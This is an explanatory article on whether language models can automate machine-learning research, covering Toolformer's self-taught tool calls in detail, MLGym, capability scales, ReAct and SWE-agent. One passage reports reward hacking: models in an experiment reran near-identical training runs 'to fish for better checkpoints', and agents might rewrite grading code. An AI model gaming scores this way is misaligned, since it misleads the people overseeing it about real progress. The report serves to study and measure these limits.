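# Toolformer, MLGym and the evidence on whether language models can run machine-learning research

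## What a machine-learning research loop is

In automated machine-learning research, language models do the work of people who build AI systems. They write training code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text, called a *token*. Programs and terminal commands are also text, so it can write those as well as prose. Researchers disagree about how much of this work the models can do, partly because their tests measure different parts of it.

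In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) built a model that taught itself when to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. In *MLGym*, Nathani, Madaan and colleagues (2025) gave models a computer terminal and told them to improve results on machine-learning tasks, most of which came with a working program. Nathani and colleagues trace research on models that act in an outside environment back to tool-using models, citing *Toolformer*, and the two papers share an author, Roberta Raileanu. But Schick and colleagues tested their model on facts, sums, dates and translation and claimed nothing about research, so its relevance to research needs an argument, starting with what machine-learning research involves.

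### Training a model and scoring it

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its *parameters*. An image classifier, for example, might take a picture and return ten probabilities, one for "cat", one for "truck" and so on. Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds in a small batch of labelled pictures and computes a *loss*, a number that is large when the model gave the right labels low probability. (For one picture the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability on the right label. The loss is 2.3 when *p* = 0.1 and about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9.) The program then works out which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the loss slightly, nudges them all, and moves on to the next batch.

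The pictures the network learns from are the *training set*. A big enough network can memorise these pictures and their labels, so its score on them doesn't show how well it will do on new ones. Researchers therefore score the finished model on a separate set of pictures, the *test set*. Careful researchers also keep a third set, the *validation set*, for choosing between versions of the model, and don't use the test set until the end.

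Somebody has to choose the *hyperparameters* of training, such as how big each nudge is (the *learning rate*), how many pictures go into a batch, and how many passes to make through the training set. Changing a hyperparameter adjusts an existing method, whereas inventing a new method means changing the method itself, for example by using another kind of layer, another loss or another rule for nudging. The line between the two is a bit blurry, and *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 140 tasks that ask for better methods, has to draw it task by task. It fixes the batch size and the number of passes, but when the task is to design a new nudging rule, it leaves open the learning-rate schedule (how the learning rate changes during training), because the schedule is part of what is being designed.

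A *baseline* is the working solution that a new result has to beat. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

### One turn of the loop

One MLGym task uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Random guessing would get 10% of them right. The baseline program gets 49.71%, and the goal is to raise that number.

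A person would start by reading the program. Suppose it makes only a few passes through the training set, and the loss was still falling when it stopped. That suggests the network had not finished learning. Testing this by training for more passes takes a one-line change and perhaps a quarter of an hour, after which accuracy is, say, 58%. But in the log, the training loss kept falling long after accuracy on unseen pictures had levelled off. The network has begun to memorise the training pictures, and more passes will not help. The person might next flip and crop the pictures at random so that the network rarely sees the same one twice.

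That is one turn of the *research loop*, in which a researcher forms an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to do next. Most of the skill is in the last two steps; someone who looked only at the 58%, for example, would have kept adding passes.

An *agent* is a language model that acts repeatedly, each time seeing the result of its last action. The model only produces text. The software around it, the *scaffold* (some papers write "harness"), gives it instructions, runs its text as a command on a computer and feeds the output back in. The full record of one run is a *trajectory*. In MLGym, a run lasts at most 50 steps of one command each. On the image task, each training command is limited to 30 minutes, which stops an agent from winning by building ever larger networks. The best result Nathani and colleagues report on that task is 89.5%.

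MLGym gives its agents a "validate" command that returns the score on the test set, and they can use it as often as they want. An agent can therefore choose its final version using the same data meant to judge that version, and the choice will tend to favor the version with the luckiest score. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at 90% accuracy the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, and the luckiest of fifty equally good versions would gain less than one point on average. Luck of that size cannot explain a climb from 50% to 89.5%, but it could well explain one agent's half-point lead over another.

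### Tool calls, score climbing and research judgement

People often treat three abilities as one: calling a tool correctly, running many experiments towards a fixed score, and choosing a question and finding a new method to answer it.

A *tool call* is text written by a model that makes outside software run and return a result to the model. Toolformer could make tool calls, but it could not have carried out the loop above. Schick and colleagues allowed it one call per input, to keep it from calling tools endlessly, and its training data held no examples of one tool's output feeding another. Their example is a question about a fact that changes over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. A sensible way to answer it is to get today's date from the calendar tool and then put a dated question to the question-answering tool. Toolformer had both tools but could not combine them. Research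 consists almost entirely of such combinations, since each experiment depends on how the previous one came out.

An agent that can chain its calls and has a score to improve may improve it a long way. MLGym measures this ability, which does not imply the ability to find new methods, because a score can rise for other reasons. One legitimate reason is tuning. Nathani and colleagues found that models usually beat the baseline through better hyperparameters and came up with no new algorithms. Lyu and colleagues, with much newer models, still found that tuning was easier for agents than invention. Tuning is useful, and many human researchers spend much of their time on it, but it is little evidence of whether agents can invent new methods.

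A score can also rise through *reward hacking*, which means raising it in a way that defeats its purpose. An agent might rewrite the code that grades it, or use a larger model where the task was to find a better one; Lyu and colleagues block both routes mechanically. Owen and Bye (2026) describe a subtler version in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They gave 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them for a new training technique. The models struggled, then reran nearly identical training runs to benefit from random variation. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of half a point, the best of twenty will average about 0.9 points above the mean, even though the technique hasn't improved. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints"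 (saved copies of the model in training).

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's answers, or of papers that contain them, in a model's training data. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, and human-designed networks passed 90% accuracy on it more than a decade ago, so a language model's training data probably includes hundreds of recipes for doing so. An agent that raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 89.5% usefully shows that it can apply known recipes in a real codebase, but shows almost nothing about whether it can discover new ones. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper to avoid this problem, but while they were finishing, new models came out that had apparently memorised the paper.

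Unlike the other two abilities, choosing a question can't be guided by a score. A researcher has to judge which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle them, and when to abandon a failed approach and start over. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and then test it. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results. Still, the same agents succeeded at the engineering and failed at the research, which is evidence against the idea that an agent capable of the first will also be capable of the second.

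### Six capability levels

Nathani and colleagues propose a scale for placing results of this kind. "State of the art" in it means the best published result.

- **Level 0, reproduction:** the agent reproduces an existing research paper, with or without the original code.
- **Level 1, baseline improvement:** the agent starts from working code that is below the state of the art and improves its score.
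- **Level 2, state of the art:** the agent matches the best published method from a task description and the literature that came before that method.
- **Level 3, novel contribution:** the agent makes a new contribution that merits publication at a top conference, such as a method that sets the state of the art on several benchmarks.
- **Level 4, groundbreaking contribution:** the agent identifies the important questions itself and produces work that could win a best-paper award.
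- **Level 5, long-term agenda:** the agent keeps choosing questions and making discoveries over weeks, months or years, up to breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel or Turing prize.

MLGym's tasks target Level 1. The scale does not measure correct tool calls, which every level assumes. Level 3 adds new methods, and Level 4 adds the choice of questions. Level 2 is hard to test because a model that has already read about the best method cannot show that it would have found it. The experiment by Owen and Bye comes close to a Level 2 test. After a correction for slower training, the best agent achieved 15% of the published method's gain.

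The MLGym scale is one team's proposal, and other teams use different scales. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use six levels that run from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the top level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with AI in mathematics and machine learning, an agent runs experiments for hours or days, but a person still supplies the idea and outlines the plan. These two scales measure how much people leave to the AI, while the MLGym scale mostly measures how good the result is. An agent that tunes learning rates all night unsupervised is therefore highly autonomous but only at Level 1 on the MLGym scale.

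Autonomy also varies between tasks within a single project. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated AI's autonomy from 1 to 5 on 11 kinds of work. Experimentation reached 4, while the design of architectures and learning algorithms was at 2 and never went above 3. These ratings are the contributors' opinions of their own project, but the gap is consistent with the experiments above.

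### Why machine learning, and why the answer matters

For practical reasons, most tests of whether AI can do research use machine learning, which Nathani and colleagues call an ideal testbed. The experiments run on computers, so an agent can do all of them from a terminal. Many finish in minutes, a program can score them, and another team can rerun them. Running all 140 tasks in MLS-Bench takes about 705 hours, roughly a month, on one high-end graphics processor.

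In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI is strongest on structured tasks where something outside the model can check the answer, and much weaker on tasks that call for novelty or scientific judgement. Automatic scoring favours structured, checkable tasks, so good results on automatically scored tests probably overstate what agents can do in the rest of science and in the parts of machine learning that no program can score.

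The answer matters beyond the field because machine learning is the science that produces the agents. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how better AI systems could take over more of the research, which would in turn yield better systems. When no people are involved, this process is often called *recursive self-improvement*. How far it will go is unsettled. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports both consensus and disagreement on this among experts at a July 2025 workshop.

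AI companies already use language models in their own research and development. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, collected the public figures for Anthropic. By November 2026, its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic measured and reported both shares itself, and the share of merged code is mainly evidence about engineering. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that internal AI systems are likely contributing.

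AISI finds that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In one Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues cite, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was setting the direction.

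## Toolformer: a model that taught itself to call tools

A language model learns to write tool calls from texts that contain them, but such texts are rare. Before 2023, some teams paid people to write examples by hand. Others put a few examples into the prompt for one task, where they already knew which tool would help. Schick and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted a model that could use several tools on any text without paid annotation or task-specific prompts. They also suspected that people would misjudge where calls belong, because what a person finds useful to look up may not be what a model lacks.

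Toolformer had a model insert tool calls into ordinary web pages, ran all of them, and kept the ones whose results made the rest of the page easier to predict. The model was then trained on the pages with those calls in place. It "taught itself" in the sense that nobody marked individual calls as good or bad, though people chose the tools, wrote a handful of examples for each, and set the rule for keeping a call.

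The model was GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and the pages came from CCNet, a cleaned collection of web text. The five tools were simple:

- a calculator that does the four basic operations and rounds to two decimal places;
- a search engine that matches keywords against Wikipedia and returns short snippets;
- a question-answering system called Atlas, itself a language model that looks up documents before it answers;
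- a translator from any of 200 languages into English;
- a calendar that returns today's date.

The method requires only that a tool's input and output be text and that someone can write a few examples of its use.

### Proposing calls and running them

The Toolformer paper includes the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." A calculator call would help just before "29%". In Toolformer's notation, the call and its result are written `[Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29]`.

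To get candidate calls, the team gave GPT-J a prompt containing an instruction to add calculator calls to a text, followed by five worked examples and the new sentence. In one example, a person goes to Paris in 1994 and stays until 2011, and the call `Calculator(2011 - 1994)` appears before "17 years". GPT-J had not yet been trained to use tools, so it could only imitate the pattern in the prompt.

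A program then calculated how likely GPT-J was to start a tool call at each position in the sentence. By default, it kept at most five positions with a probability above 5% and sampled up to five calls at each. Good places for a calculator or translator call are rarer, so for those two tools the team dropped the 5% minimum and allowed up to 20 positions with up to ten calls each. A single sentence could produce 200 candidate calculator calls, most of them bad. These might include both `Calculator(400 / 1400)` and `Calculator(1400 - 400)`.

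The prompt contains the whole sentence, so GPT-J already has "29%" in its input when it proposes a call to go before that number. This makes it much easier to propose a good call than when the model is writing new text and the answer isn't there yet. It also led to some calls that translated a phrase appearing only after the call, which is impossible when writing from left to right, so the team deleted them.

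Next the program ran every call and recorded the result. The calculator calls ran a short Python script, while the question-answering calls ran a second language model millions of times.

To save computation, the team tried some tools only on selected pages. For the calculator, they kept passages where three numbers appeared close together and one was the result of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing the other two. They also kept passages with a phrase such as "average of" before a number, and a random 1% of other texts with at least three numbers. For the calendar, they needed the date a page was written, so they took it from the web address, which worked for about 18% of pages. These are human hints about where a tool is likely to help, so they slightly weaken the claim that the model taught itself.

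### The filter

The filter uses the usual training loss, −log *p*, with *p* now the probability of the token that actually came next. For a call at position *i* in a text *x*, the program computes a weighted loss over the tokens that follow:

*L*(*z*) = −Σ *w*ₜ · log *p*(*x*ᵢ₊ₜ | *z*, all tokens of *x* before *x*ᵢ₊ₜ), summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

Here *z* is extra text that the program puts in front. The weights for the next five tokens are in the proportions 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and all later tokens have zero weight. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3, makes them add up to one, so the first token counts for a third of the total. This favours calls that stand immediately before the information they supply.

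The program computes this loss with three different texts in front: nothing at all, the call without its result, and the call with its result. Write *L*⁺ for the loss with the call and its result, and *L*⁻ for the smaller of the other two losses. The program keeps the call if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that people set for each tool. (During filtering the call goes in front of the entire text, although in the training data it will stand in the middle. GPT-J had never seen calls in the middle of sentences, and the interruption itself would have made its predictions worse.)

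Toolformer's filter compares the loss with a call and its result to the smaller of two other losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The call without its result is included because the call itself contains information. `Calculator(400 / 1400)` indicates that a ratio is coming, even if the call is never run, and a question such as "What other name is Pittsburgh known by?" indicates that a nickname is coming. If the filter compared only against no call, it would count hints that GPT-J had written into the question as benefits of the tool. The loss with no call is included because a strange-looking call might disrupt the model's predictions so badly that adding any result would seem to help.

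The calculation below for the participants sentence uses the real weights but invented probabilities. For simplicity, the tool's result affects only the first token.

| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.333 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| % | 0.267 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ) | 0.200 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| passed | 0.133 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
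| the | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Weighted loss** | | **1.51** | **1.28** | **0.48** |

*L*⁻ is the smaller of 1.51 and 1.28, so the call's score is 1.28 − 0.48 = 0.80. The call is kept at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.0 or 2.0. Compared with "no call" alone, the score would have been 1.03, and the call would also have been kept at 1.0. The difference of 0.23 is how much the formula lowers the loss without its result, and taking the minimum excludes that amount from the score.

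The example also shows how strict the thresholds are. When a result helps with only the token right after the call, the score is a third of the natural logarithm of the factor by which that token's probability rises. To reach 0.5, the result must make the token about 4.5 times as likely. To reach 1.0, it must make it 20 times as likely, and to reach 2.0, about 400 times, which is possible only if the model first gave the token a probability below 0.25%. A result that helps with several tokens in a row can reach the same score with a smaller improvement on each. In a conference talk, Schick and colleagues worked through the Pittsburgh question, where the text continues with "the Steel City". The losses were 2.5 with no call, 2.1 with the unanswered question and 0.8 with the answer, for a score of 1.3.

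### What survived, and the training

Very few calculator calls passed the filter. At a threshold of 1.0, more than a million documents yielded 994 calculator examples, compared with 60,974 for Wikipedia search. At 2.0, only 138 calculator examples remained. Schick and colleagues used 1.0 for most tools but lowered the threshold to 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which gave 3,680 and 3,156 examples respectively. They capped each tool at 25,000 examples. By these counts, calculator examples made up about 5% of a training set of roughly 71,000.

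High scores mostly went to sensible calls. One page listed something as open on "Friday, March 10", and a calendar call that returned Thursday, March 9 scored 2.11. A medical text reported that 85 patients (23%) had reached hospital alive, and GPT-J generated a call to divide 85 by 23, which gave a meaningless result and scored −0.02.

But the filter measures only whether a result helps GPT-J predict the next few words, not whether it is relevant. One web page contained the phrase "Catch this fast train to success!", and GPT-J proposed searching Wikipedia for "Fast train success". The search returned an unrelated passage about "Fast Train", a 1971 single by the band April Wine, yet this lowered the loss by 0.92. That clears the 0.5 threshold but falls just short of the 1.0 that the team used for Wikipedia search. A good translation of a Portuguese heading about schools in Jersey lowered the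 loss by only 0.70. Schick and colleagues argue that some bad calls in the training data may help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

A less obvious problem with the score is that the filter treats the web page as correct. If a page gives the wrong percentage, a correct calculator result would make the printed number *less* likely, and the filter would discard the call.

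The last step was to train GPT-J, using ordinary next-token training, on the pages with the surviving calls and results written into them. This took about ten hours on eight A100 graphics processors, a small job even in 2023. Apart from the calls and results, the pages were unchanged web text, which was meant to keep the model from losing its general abilities. Schick and colleagues checked this with *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 9.9 to 10.3, but it rose by the same amount when they trained GPT-J on the same kind of web pages without calls, so the calls themselves did no measurable harm.

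The finished model generates text as usual until it has written a tool call and the arrow that comes before the result. The software then pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and the closing bracket, and lets the model continue.

A prompt with a few examples already got GPT-J to write calls, but prompting alone may not make tools useful. *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) reports on more than 340 experiments that prompted GPT-3 and two Google models to use tools, without training them to do so. The experiments covered several ways of demonstrating tools, including inline calls like Toolformer's. In almost all settings, the models did no better with tools than without them. Jacovi thought that training models to use tools looked more promising, and the field was already moving in that direction.

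### Scores against a model 25 times larger

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. The more useful comparisons were with three versions of GPT-J: the original, one trained further on the same web pages without calls, and Toolformer itself with its calls switched off. Together, these comparisons separate the effects of training on more web text, seeing calls in training, and using the tools.

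| Model | T-REx (missing facts) | ASDiv (arithmetic problems) | WebQuestions | TriviaQA | Dateset (dates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 31.9 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 43.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-J, more web text | 33.2 | 9.6 | 18.4 | 45.6 | 2.9 |
| Toolformer, calls off | 34.9 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 46.7 | 5.9 |
| Toolformer | 53.5 | 40.4 | 26.3 | 48.8 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 39.8 | 14.0 | 29.0 | 65.9 | 0.8 |

All scores are percentages, and the marking was lenient. On T-REx, where the model completes a statement such as one about a birthplace, an answer was marked correct if its first five words included the right one. On ASDiv, only the first number in the answer was marked.

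Toolformer's largest gains came from calling tools while answering. On ASDiv, training on text that contained tool calls raised the score from 9.6 to 14.8 even with the tools switched off, perhaps because the model learned some arithmetic from the results in that text. Switching the calculator on added another 25.6 points. Across the three arithmetic benchmarks, Toolformer called the calculator on 97.9% of problems.

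Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 on these tests, but it had tools that GPT-3 lacked, including a calculator. On T-REx and its two sister tests, it sent 98.1% of the questions to Atlas, a separate model trained to answer factual questions with access to documents. The T-REx result therefore compares GPT-J plus Atlas with GPT-3 alone. It shows that GPT-J had learned to write usable questions for Atlas and copy the answers into place, not that its 6.7 billion parameters held more facts than GPT-3's 175 billion.

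The team also disabled tools that would have made a test too easy. Toolformer could not search Wikipedia on T-REx, whose statements come from Wikipedia, and could not call Atlas on the question-answering sets. With only the search engine left on the question-answering sets, it beat every version of GPT-J but trailed GPT-3 by 2.7 points on WebQuestions and 17 on TriviaQA. Schick and colleagues attribute the gap to the search engine, which often returned pages that did not match the query, and to Toolformer's inability to rephrase a failed query.

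Toolformer did worse on multilingual questions, each asked in one of six languages and paired with an English paragraph containing the answer. Allowing tool calls improved its scores in all six languages. Compared with the original GPT-J, Toolformer scored clearly higher in Spanish (20.6 against 15.2) and Vietnamese, about the same in Hindi, and lower in German, Chinese and Arabic (3.7 against 8.2). Most of the decline came from the extra training on mostly English web pages. Toolformer called the translator on only 7.3% of Hindi questions, against 64% to 95% in the other languages.

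The team repeated the method on four smaller models, using three of the tools, to see how large a model must be to benefit from them. The tools made little difference at 124 and 355 million parameters and began to help at about 775 million. Wikipedia search was an exception that helped the smaller models too, perhaps because almost any phrase makes a valid query. The gap in performance with and without tools was still large for the biggest model tested, which had 6.7 billion parameters.

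The gains from tools did not all carry over to a newer model. For the final version of the paper, later in 2023, Schick and colleagues tried the method on LLaMA, which is about the same size as GPT-J, and found that weaker tools such as the Wikipedia search were no longer useful. On TriviaQA, the LLaMA version scored 57.8 with calls and 60.2 without, because the search results distracted it. Plain LLaMA, with no calculator, scored 41.0 on ASDiv, about the same as Toolformer's 40.4. The attempt to teach LLaMA to use the calculator failed. About half of the original documents yielded only 401 examples, and the trained model never called the tool.

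So a tool helps only when the model can use it but can't do the task well without it. Within months, models no longer needed the calculator or the keyword search. The scores in the table and the comparison with GPT-3 are now outdated, but the format of the tool call has lasted.

The scores also depend heavily on the prompt, which is another reason not to rely on the exact numbers. Plain LLaMA scored 26.7 on TriviaQA with the wording the team had used for GPT-J, and 59.2 with a standard question-and-answer wording. That 32-point difference, from the prompt alone, is larger than nearly every gap in the table.

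### Who decides when to call?

*Toolformer*'s abstract describes a model trained to decide "which APIs to call" and when. An API is the interface through which one program calls another. The claim that the model decides when to call an API depends on a detail of how the team ran it.

Normally, software takes the model's most likely next token at each step. Toolformer made rather few calls under that rule, so Schick and colleagues had it start a call whenever the opening bracket was among the *k* most likely tokens, with *k* = 10. They introduced the cap of one call per input at the same time. Changing *k* had the following effect on two of the benchmarks.

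| *k* | T-REx: share with a call | T-REx: score | WebQuestions: share with a call | WebQuestions: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (calls off) | 0% | 34.9 | 0% | 18.9 |
| 1 (normal) | 40.3% | 47.8 | 8.5% | 19.3 |
| 3 | 82.8% | 52.9 | 99.3% | 26.3 |
| 10 | 98.1% | 53.5 | 100% | 26.3 |

With *k* = 1, Toolformer is fairly good at deciding when to call a tool, at least on T-REx. It answered 59.7% of the questions without a call and got 44.3% of those right, well above its average of 34.9% on all questions with calls off. These figures imply that the remaining questions were harder, and that without tools it would have answered only about 21% of them correctly. With tools it answered 53% of them correctly. This is *calibration* in a loose sense, meaning that the model calls a tool where it would otherwise fail.

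With *k* = 10, the scores are higher but the calibration is gone. On WebQuestions, the model called a tool every time, just as a rule to always search would have done. The 26.3 in the results table is therefore evidence that Toolformer could write a useful query, but not that it could identify when one was needed. Setting *k* to 10 was sensible for raising scores, since the tests didn't penalize tool calls, but it means that people made much of the decision about when to call a tool.

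Newer models still sometimes misjudge when to use a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a web search and a calculator. One task was to describe people, places and things that had come up in real chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose. Picking the better of the answers with and without a search for each item afterward would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39% of items. GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often, on 32% of items, but often on the wrong ones.

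The 0.94 figure is somewhat inflated by luck, because it comes from taking the better of two answers that vary at random. Picking the best of several identical training runs has the same effect. The arithmetic evidence doesn't have this problem. Several of the models called the calculator on nearly every multiplication, including ones they could do without it.

The cause may be less a lack of information about when a tool is needed than a failure to use that information. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six open models 2,250 single-step test tasks, a third of them easy enough to do without tools. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. The team then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes before it writes anything. Given one task that needed a tool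 and one that didn't, the classifier would rank them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. When the team used it to steer the models, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Toolformer's results at *k* = 1 were a small early sign of the same thing, because the model's probability of starting a call carried information about whether it needed one. Setting *k* = 10 discarded most of that information.

### Is the filter a research loop?

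The argument for including Toolformer in a history of automated research is that its method roughly resembles running experiments. GPT-J proposed a call, software ran it, and a filter kept or dropped it according to whether the loss showed that it had helped. Each call was a small hypothesis, for instance that knowing 400/1400 would help to predict the next word, and each got a fair test. If the call were a change to the training program, and the loss were accuracy on the test set, the process would begin to resemble the CIFAR-10 example, where somebody tries a change, trains the network and keeps what works.

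Toolformer's method does resemble the research loop, but only loosely, mainly because it lacks the step where a result changes what happens next. GPT-J generated its 200 candidate calls for a sentence independently, so none took account of how another had turned out. Schick and colleagues went through the cycle of proposing, running and keeping calls once, then trained the model on the calls they had kept. They suggested repeating the cycle with the improved model to find more calculator examples, but that model would only make better guesses on average. It still would not look at a failed call and work out why it had failed, which is where most of the skill in the research loop lies.

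People, not GPT-J, also decided what counted as a useful call. They chose to score calls by prediction loss over five tokens, with a threshold of 0.5 or 1.0. Most tests of research agents also use a measure chosen by people, so this doesn't disqualify the comparison, but it means Toolformer is clearly a case of improving a given score. Toolformer has no level on the MLGym scale, since even Level 0 needs an agent that can act more than once.

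A subtler difference is that Toolformer's filter needs the answer to exist already. It could grade millions of calls without human labels because the web text already contained answers such as "29%". New research has no existing text to check an attempt against, so a team using the same method needs another way to grade attempts, such as the accuracy of a trained network. Where such a score exists, sampling many attempts and training on the good ones works for whole research runs as well as for single calls, and several teams have since done it.

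*Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025) follows Toolformer's general method but uses a different test for which examples to keep. Llama 3 8B attempted quiz questions and school arithmetic with tools, and the researchers kept the attempts that ended in the right answer. In one variant, they kept only questions that the model got right with tools and wrong without them. This is close to Toolformer's comparison of *L*⁺ with *L*⁻, but it tests for a correct answer instead of predictable text. The results were modest, with a gain of 3.7% on questions about obscure subjects and a mix of gains and losses on the other three datasets. A correct final answer is a better goal than a predictable next word, but it is a cruder test of a tool call, since a model can reach the right answer despite a useless call.

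*RLP* (2025) kept prediction as the measure but applied it to the model's own reasoning instead of tool calls. It scores passages of reasoning by how much they raise the probability of the next token in ordinary text, and uses that score as a reward during training. This raised the average score of a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%. The basic idea behind Toolformer's filter therefore also worked for reasoning.

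*OpenVisTool* (2026), a related project on tools that work on images, filters training examples by whether the tool interactions help a model reach the answer, rather than only by whether the answer was right. To test this, its developers took the calls and results produced by the trained models, removed all reasoning and final answers, and gave the rest to the original, untrained model. Calls from the model trained on the more strictly filtered examples helped the original model more. This is good evidence that the calls themselves had become more informative. Toolformer included no comparable test.

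### The limits the developers named

Schick and colleagues were frank about what the method could not do, and some of their limits matter much more for research than others.

Toolformer produced very few calculator examples, mostly because web pages seldom contain arithmetic that needs checking. Records of somebody running an experiment, reading the log and changing course are even rarer, so a method that depends on finding good places for a call in existing text would have very little material for teaching that process.

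The phrasing of an input could also affect whether Toolformer called a tool. These effects average out over the thousands of questions in a benchmark, but in a fifty-step project where each step depends on the last, one missed call could spoil every later step.

Toolformer also did not account for how much computing a call required. Looking up the date took almost none and running Atlas took much more, but the filter and the decoding rule treated them alike. In machine-learning research the most common call is a training run, and on MLGym's image task one run may take 30 minutes. An agent that called its training program as freely as Toolformer called its search engine could use 25 hours of computing in 50 steps.

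Toolformer's most serious limits for research concern combining calls. It could not browse through search results or refine a query after seeing what came back. It also could not chain its calls, and removing the cap of one call per input would not have fixed that, because GPT-J had generated the training calls for each tool separately. *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey from the same month, noted this restriction and called multi-step tool use a promising direction for an agent built on a language model. Later systems achieved multi-step tool use by feeding every result back to the model before it chose its next action.

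## From single tool calls to agents that run experiments

The technique that lets a model chain its tool calls slightly predates Toolformer. In October 2022, four months before the Toolformer paper, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a language model alternate between writing down its reasoning and taking an action. The software added the result of each action to the model's input before the model chose its next step.

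This is enough to handle the footballer question that Toolformer could not. With Toolformer's tools, a ReAct run might begin like this (an invented example):

```
Thought: The answer changes over time, so I need today's date first.
Action: Calendar()
Observation: Today is Friday, March 10, 2023.
Action: QA("Which club does Lionel Messi play for in March 2023?")
```

The model writes the thoughts and actions, and the scaffold supplies the observations. The second call contains a date returned by the first. At step *t*, the model chooses an action from its *context*, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which holds every observation and action so far. A thought counts as an action, but it has no effect outside the model and returns no observation. It is added to the context so that later steps can use it.

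The same cycle lets a model refine a failed search, which Toolformer also could not do. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, three commands. `search` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles to try if the page did not exist. `lookup` found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` submitted an answer. PaLM needed only a few worked examples in its prompt to use these commands, with no further training.

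ReAct's first scores were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% right, while PaLM reasoning step by step with no tools got 29.4%. On FEVER, a test of checking factual claims, ReAct led 60.9% to 56.3%. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and a frequent one was repeating the same thought and action despite the feedback the model received.

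The written thoughts may not help much, since removing them from the prompt lowered scores by only about two points on each test. *ReAct* also reports large gains on a text game about household chores, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on that game to how closely the worked examples resembled the test tasks. That criticism doesn't apply to the observations, because the model can't put today's date into a question until the calendar has returned it, whatever it writes in its thoughts.

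### Commands for working on code

Three commands are enough to search Wikipedia, but changing a program takes many more, and the models of 2024 often struggled with the ordinary ones. The Linux shell, the usual text interface to a computer, has no simple command for replacing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning if the replacement breaks the program. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, kept ReAct's cycle and designed new commands for it:

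- **Searching:** the agent can look for file names or for text inside files. A search with more than 50 hits returns none of them, only a suggestion to be more specific.
- **Viewing:** `open` shows up to 100 numbered lines of a file, and the agent can scroll or jump to a line.
- **Editing:** `edit 404:407` replaces those four lines with new text. A syntax checker rejects edits that would break the file and shows the error. If the edit is valid, the agent sees the changed lines at once.
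- **Running:** the agent can still use ordinary shell commands, for example to run the program or its tests.

To keep the context short, the software also shrinks every observation except the last five to a single line.

Yang and colleagues tested SWE-agent on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from 12 Python packages, where a fix counts only if the package's tests pass. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which read some relevant files and wrote a fix in one go.

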